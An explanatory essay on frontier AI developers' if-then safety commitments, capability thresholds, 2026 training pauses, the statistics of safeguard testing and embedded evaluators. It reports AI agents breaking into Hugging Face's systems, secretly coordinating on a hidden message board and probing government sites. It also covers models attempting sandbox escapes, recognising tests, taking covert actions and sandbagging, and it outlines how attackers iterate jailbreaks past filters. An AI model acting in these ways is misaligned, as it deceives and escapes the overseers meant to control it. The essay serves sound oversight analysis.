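Many outcome commitments in AI are if-then commitments, which require specific safeguards once a model has a specific dangerous ability. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, from companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean internet company Naver.

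If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in twenty years can accept the same rule, because it requires little of the developer until a model crosses the threshold. The developer also avoids paying for heavy protections on models that don't need them.

### From a named danger to a halt

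The developer first decides which dangers to cover. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's policy focused on weapons of mass destruction and on models that could operate or do AI research without people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, also covers cyberattacks. A danger that the policy doesn't cover triggers no required safeguards or pause. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025).

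Next, the developer sets a threshold for each danger. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covered models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds. In March 2025 Anthropic added another for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state's weapons programme. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

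OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a goal.

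The developer then tests its models, and the timing matters because a model can cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the processing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The policy also required a safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous.

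Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning at 100 units. If a model just passes at 99 units, the company must test it again by 396, so the warning comes before the model reaches 600. Without the buffer, a model could pass at 599 units and reach 2,396 before the company had to test it again.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must apply the required safeguards. Anthropic had one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights. In October 2024 it planned four layers of protection against misuse:

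- access controls, with looser settings only for users it had vetted
- classifiers that work in real time
- slower and more thorough checks of completed conversations
- a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training

If the safeguards are missing, the developer stops, as Anthropic promised in 2023. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold, to give it time to work out further protections.

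The effect of a pause also depends on which activity stops. Holding back a release keeps criminals from using the model through a website, but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights from the company, or the model from misbehaving while the company tests it. Only stopping training or internal use addresses those dangers.

### Safeguards as methods and safeguards as results

Most of the security measures Anthropic planned in October 2024 are methods. One entry reads "Implement multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code". This should prevent any one employee from having standing access to the weights. The list also includes office sweeps for listening devices and fake model weights to catch intruders. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

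OpenAI defined the safeguards for Astra, a model it was preparing to release in September 2026, by the results they must achieve. The safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors from using Astra to develop exploits" for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful, unauthorised actions by the model.

An inspector can easily check the code reviews, but to check that safeguards "robustly prevent" an attack, the inspector has to decide how many failures are too many.

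Like other means standards, a list of methods can go out of date. Anthropic's plan suggested that a small model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the company had committed to using those two models, they would have been monitoring a model far more capable than either by late 2026.

### Anthropic's third-level protections

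Anthropic activated its third-level protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because of the model's growing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out crossing the weapons threshold for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

This was enough because Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a new model was far enough below the threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. Anthropic's own experts judged how much doubt there was, although the written policy determined how to respond to it. Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional.

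If the burden of proof had been reversed, Anthropic could have kept its ordinary protections until somebody showed that the model seriously helped people make a weapon. A fully convincing experiment to show that would require people to try to make a weapon.

Anthropic added classifiers that block detailed help with these weapons in real time. It also monitored conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. This limit works because the weights are very large. At 1 gigabyte an hour, for example, a thief would need about six weeks to copy 1,000 gigabytes, and the company might notice in that time.

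Anthropic had published plans for much of this seven months earlier. The protections were ready when Opus 4 was, so the company did not have to pause. This is some of the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a developer does, because the threshold gave Anthropic a reason to build protections before it needed them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a company with valuable weights would want to protect them from theft anyway.

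### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some work in the second half of 2026. The table shows the main cases and whether a written rule seems to have required each one.

| Work that stopped | Duration | Developer's reason | Rule or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by August 18 | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring | Probably management's choice |
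| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To set higher safety and security requirements first | Unclear, as the framework may have required it |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment | Management's choice |
| Anthropic's use of each new frontier model to improve future models | First 14 days after training | To take a first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI | Management's choice, which created a new rule |

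Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data.

News reports gave different reasons for OpenAI's two-week pause. Forlini cited both the framework's rule about Critical models and the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. ABC News' headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), mentions only the incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

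In its August 18 statement, OpenAI gave the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It said it had slowed down because it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, and it cited no rule that required the pause. Altman described something closer to a general promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outpacing safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

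The dates also suggest that management chose the two-week pause. OpenAI described it in the past tense on August 18, so it must have begun by about August 4, but the company did not determine until August 7 that Astra might have Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. Managers may have seen worrying results from Astra before August 7, but no formal finding had yet triggered the rule.

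The delay to the largest training run is harder to classify, because it continued after August 7. If OpenAI treated a possible Critical model like a confirmed one, its framework would have required at least some of this delay. But OpenAI attributed the delay to new security requirements for the training environment. It restarted the run on August 28 and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

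Both pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products. It also paused some work other than training. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them one by one as it judged them safe.

OpenAI also adopted a much faster kind of conditional pause. If its monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike a capability threshold, this trigger depends on what the model has done.

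In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. As with the Hugging Face incident, the company acted after its models had already done something alarming.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training the next generation, and needed time to reach that standard. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals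 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic's management chose this delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, and in April it clarified that it could still pause even when its policy didn't require it.

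Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November. Amodei's announcement of the delay doesn't mention the activation or cite any rule.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models at the same time. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Deutscher adds that OpenAI said it had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its next flagship model.

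The waiting period, by contrast, also applies to future models. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Anthropic is trying this "as an experiment". Amodei wants a law that would set the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

This waiting period ends after 14 days, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model, while a conditional pause lasts until the safeguards are ready. The fixed length makes the waiting period easier to check and harder to prolong by accident. However, Anthropic could fully keep the commitment and then start using a model it didn't understand.

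Critics thought a 14-day waiting period was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six waiting periods would total 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, judges the waiting period more favourably than the training delay. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

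A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend its compute on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would barely slow it down. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

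### Where the sequence breaks

Vague thresholds cause problems even for a developer that wants to follow its own rules. In early 2026, Anthropic described one of its thresholds as the point at which AI could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

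A threshold based on researchers' productivity could differ greatly from one based on the pace of AI progress. Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year, 4 from researchers' ideas and 6 from additional compute. If a model doubles what researchers achieve, progress rises to 14 points a year. The model has crossed a threshold that requires productivity to double, but it is well short of one that requires progress to double to 20 points a year.

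OpenAI's Critical threshold is more concrete but still depends on words such as "many" and "hardened". Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical, but the classification of a model with weaker results would be much easier to dispute.

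In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks of the model pursuing aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. It had likewise taken a precaution with Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model had crossed a threshold.

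Tests can also be late or incomplete. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, and that the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

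A three-day delay probably did little harm. Losing the buffer matters more, because without it even a test run on schedule can come after the model has become dangerous. Anthropic said it couldn't confidently predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute, so it had relied on rough predictions and what it had observed so far.

The Hugging Face incident is an example of a bigger timing problem, because the danger appeared during testing, before release and below the highest threshold. The models that broke out had not been designated Critical in cybersecurity, since Astra was the first OpenAI model to be, and it was not involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. According to Forlini, the agents had also worked together for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

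The hardest problem to fix may be that the developer decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. On September 1, OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a big improvement, but somebody still has to decide whether 91.5% is enough. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). In practice the attacker would also have to get past classifiers and account monitoring, and a trick that failed once would probably fail again. OpenAI did not state a refusal rate below which it would have withheld the model.

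It also tested whether Astra would cheat in the way that had led to the Hugging Face incident. In a simulation without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A test designed around a company's last accident will probably catch a repeat of it but may miss other kinds.

A developer can also change the standard itself. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated its third-level protections, Anthropic narrowed the threats that its security standard had to cover. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet, because skilled employees who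 already have access are among the hardest thieves to stop.

According to Fortune, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said that the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's decision could therefore lead another developer to weaken its safeguards.

Two developers can also judge the same kind of risk differently. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, Axios reports. Each company may have been right about its own models, but each was interpreting its own rules, and outsiders had no common standard for comparing their judgments.

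Both companies now want governments to use thresholds too. Amodei proposed that the government block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

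Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks officials who decide whether to block a model can't avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing a model's risks is too immature. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

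## Checking whether a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard works

Officials or developer staff deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release rely mostly on tests. An if-then commitment needs capability tests to detect dangerous abilities and safeguard tests to find ways past the protections around those abilities.

A developer that wants to carry on as normal hopes tests will show that its model can't help build a weapon, or that nobody can get such help past the filters. Unfortunately, tests are much better at proving that the model can help, or that someone can get past the filters.

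### Why a failed attempt proves little

One success can show that a model has an ability. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser, so they know that it can. If Astra had failed, the cause could have been a lack of skill, but it could also have been poor tools, too little time, or safety training that made it refuse.

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to perform at its best. A developer may have only weeks for it before a planned release, while a thief with stolen weights could spend months. A 2024 review by Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods. People also find better methods after a model is tested, so a model that passed in March could be dangerous by September without having changed.

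Chance also affects test results. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, testers who try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95¹⁰), while a criminal who runs it 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success.

### Estimating a speed-up

Some thresholds are quantities that have to be estimated, so no single feat can show that a model has crossed them. One example is Anthropic's threshold of two years of AI progress in one year. Williams and Freund note that its baseline is the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024.

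Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below double and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

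METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on an index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

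The comparison period also affects whether a threshold appears to have been crossed. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which is mostly later than the period in Anthropic's threshold. If progress in METR's period was already 1.3 times as fast as in Anthropic's, a further speed-up of about 1.5 times would double the older rate. A developer that wanted to stay below its threshold could choose a favorable index and period without falsifying anything.

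### How much a clean result is worth

Safeguard tests have a similar problem. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but even a thousand unsuccessful attacks don't rule out that a different one would work. But if the attacks are a fair sample of those the safeguard will face and none succeed, testers can put an upper limit on how often it fails.

Suppose a safeguard fails against a fraction *p* of attacks, and trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and any higher rate would make it smaller. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

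| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | 10 |

So a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. With a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the developer then fixes the flaw that caused the failure, it has changed the safeguard and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

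The same reasoning applies to Astra, which made no break-in attempts in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had run the simulation 100 times (an invented number), Astra's true rate of break-in attempts could still be as high as 3%. That would be far below the earlier model's 56%, but it would still mean 30 break-in attempts in every 1,000 similar tasks.

A computer can easily run 30,000 trials, but an expert who spent ten minutes judging each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Testers can use a program to judge the answers instead, as the US AI Safety Institute did in a 2024 test of a Claude model's safeguards. But if the program misses a fifth of the failures, the developer needs 37,500 trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

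The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team writes 100 attacks and runs each 300 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the wording of the attack, the team has 30,000 results but only about 100 independent trials, so the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 1 in 10,000.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable for accidental failures, such as when a customer words a question badly, but not for attacks, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

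If an attacker could word a request in a million ways and 50 of them get past a filter, the failure rate for a randomly chosen wording is 1 in 20,000. A tester who tries 30,000 random wordings has about a 22% chance of finding none of the 50, and would then conclude, correctly, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But instead of choosing wordings at random, an attacker can study the filter's refusals, change one thing at a time and keep whatever gets him closer. Once he posts a working version online, anyone can copy it, and the filter may then fail nearly every time.

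A developer can learn more about attackers by measuring how much work they need to do to get past the filter. It could report, for example, that ten skilled people spent 50 hours each attacking the filter, and that the best of them needed 40 hours to get through. A reader can compare this with the time a real criminal might spend. The comparison depends on the testers being about as good as the criminals. With AI agents to help them, both testers and criminals could get far more done in 50 hours in 2026 than in 2023.

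### Models that recognise a test

A test can also become unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

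Models in that experiment were asked directly whether they were looking at a test. A model that can answer that question won't necessarily consider it unprompted, or behave differently if it does.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of this, and more common when they made the models less aware. So the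 fall in covert actions may overstate how much the training would improve behaviour in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists later joint work by the two organisations on how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do. It also reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. A model that has learned to satisfy graders could do well on a safety test for that reason alone.

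A model could learn to detect safety tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect laboratory tests. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 safety tests, and the model recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. If all 3,000 come back clean, the developer might report an upper bound of 0.1% on the model's rate of misbehaviour. But only 300 of the tests show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the bound should be 1%. The developer usually can't tell which 300 tests the model failed to recognise.

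Models' ability to recognise tests weakens any commitment that depends on passing one. A developer could keep a promise not to release a model that fails, and still release one that behaves well only in tests. Capability thresholds have the same weakness if a model deliberately does badly on the tests, because the developer would then never apply the safeguards that crossing the threshold should trigger. More realistic tests help, and so do records of what models did in real work, where there was no test to recognise.

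### Who does the checking

The developer knows its models best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company later argued this gave it an incentive not to do so. They describe the newer policy, under which Anthropic sets its goals and judges its own progress, as the company "grading its own homework". Developers do sometimes reach unfavorable conclusions about their own models, though. After running more tests of its own, OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical and accepted stricter requirements as a result.

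An outside reviewer can check the developer's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's own evidence was probably too weak to support the conclusion.

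This kind of review depends on what the developer shares and allows to be published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it. Anthropic did neither, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know how many critical reviews it has blocked. A contractor that hopes for more work has another reason to soften its criticism.

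Government institutes can run their own tests without the developer's money. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, with each institute running its own tests. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). But a test just before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

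Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could notice such problems earlier. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them. The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, although banks can't choose their supervisors and Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR.

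### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares two of the arrangements. The redaction and payment terms for METR come from its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

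| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six people with employee-like access to internal tools | Six weeks on site with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| **Right to publish** | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
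| **Redaction** | Anthropic could remove any non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on what was missing | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| **Who pays** | No payment from Anthropic, which supplied equipment, workspace and free use of its models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers compute and provides equipment and workspace |

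Anthropic's terms are a clear improvement on its earlier veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't block the team's reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. That power mattered a great deal in November, when Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, and METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

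Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reasonably defends some secrecy on the grounds that some safety information would help criminals and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. A rival could also use those details to speed up its own work, which would be worse for safety. But the power to withhold information also lets a company hide evidence that is embarrassing rather than dangerous, and only the evaluator can tell the public which it was. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Embedded evaluators could assess redactions this way every time.

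OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is probably the most serious restriction, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them, but the public won't. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

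Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether models do so in tests or in internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

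In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's arrangement gives them much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

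Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, but he is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. He has more doubts about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and says its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

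*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, which affects when the public hears about them. Security researchers also allow time to fix software flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker when the finding is that a company broke a promise.

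Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Donations fund METR, but it still needs developers to give it access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Staff can also have conflicts of interest. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

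The teams are also small. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. A team that size can question a company's main argument in that time, but it can't repeat the company's tests.

### The contrast with a share of compute

Checking what share of its compute a developer spends on safety is easier than checking whether a model has crossed a threshold or a safeguard works. Logs record the jobs that ran, and an auditor can examine them months later. The auditor can be off by several percentage points and still distinguish a developer that spends 33% on safety from one that spends 2%. A safety evaluator has to find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, and has no record of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

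But the compute share is a much weaker measure of danger. Suppose one developer spends 20% of its research compute on safety and releases a model that will explain how to grow a pathogen to anyone who phrases the request as a poem. Another spends 5%, finds a similar flaw in its model and fixes it before release. An auditor checking compute shares would rate the first developer higher, even though its model would fail a test that used a few poems.

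An embedded evaluator could check both spending pledges and outcome commitments, since they would work where the logs and the models are kept. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusion. The 6% that Anthropic published for its week in July is therefore still the company's own figure.

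## What holds a developer to a promise that has become costly

An audit can show that a developer has broken a promise, but it can't make the developer keep it. Promising to pause costs a company very little at first, but could cost it billions once a model crosses the threshold that triggers the pause.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) sets out the problem. In one of its examples, a government wants to stop people building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build on the flood plain anyway.

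An AI developer can be in the same position as that government. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its pause clause will apply, and that a pause would cost $6 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $600 million, so it is worth making if it earns $1 billion worth of trust from recruits, customers and governments. But if a model then crosses the threshold, the pause will cost $6 billion, and the company will already have had most of the benefit. If breaking the promise would cost $1 billion in lost trust, a company that cares only about money will break it.

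Real managers also care about safety, and some would pause without having promised to. The promise matters when they would rather carry on, and then it holds only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. Laws and public scrutiny can make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious, and rivals can reduce the disadvantage of keeping it by accepting the same restriction.

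### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 is the best test so far of such a promise. Under it, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of ability. Anthropic hoped the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. It also expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

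The policy always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version had one for an "extreme emergency", and the second version allowed a much broader one. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the company's safeguards conditional in principle, though the clause was in a footnote.

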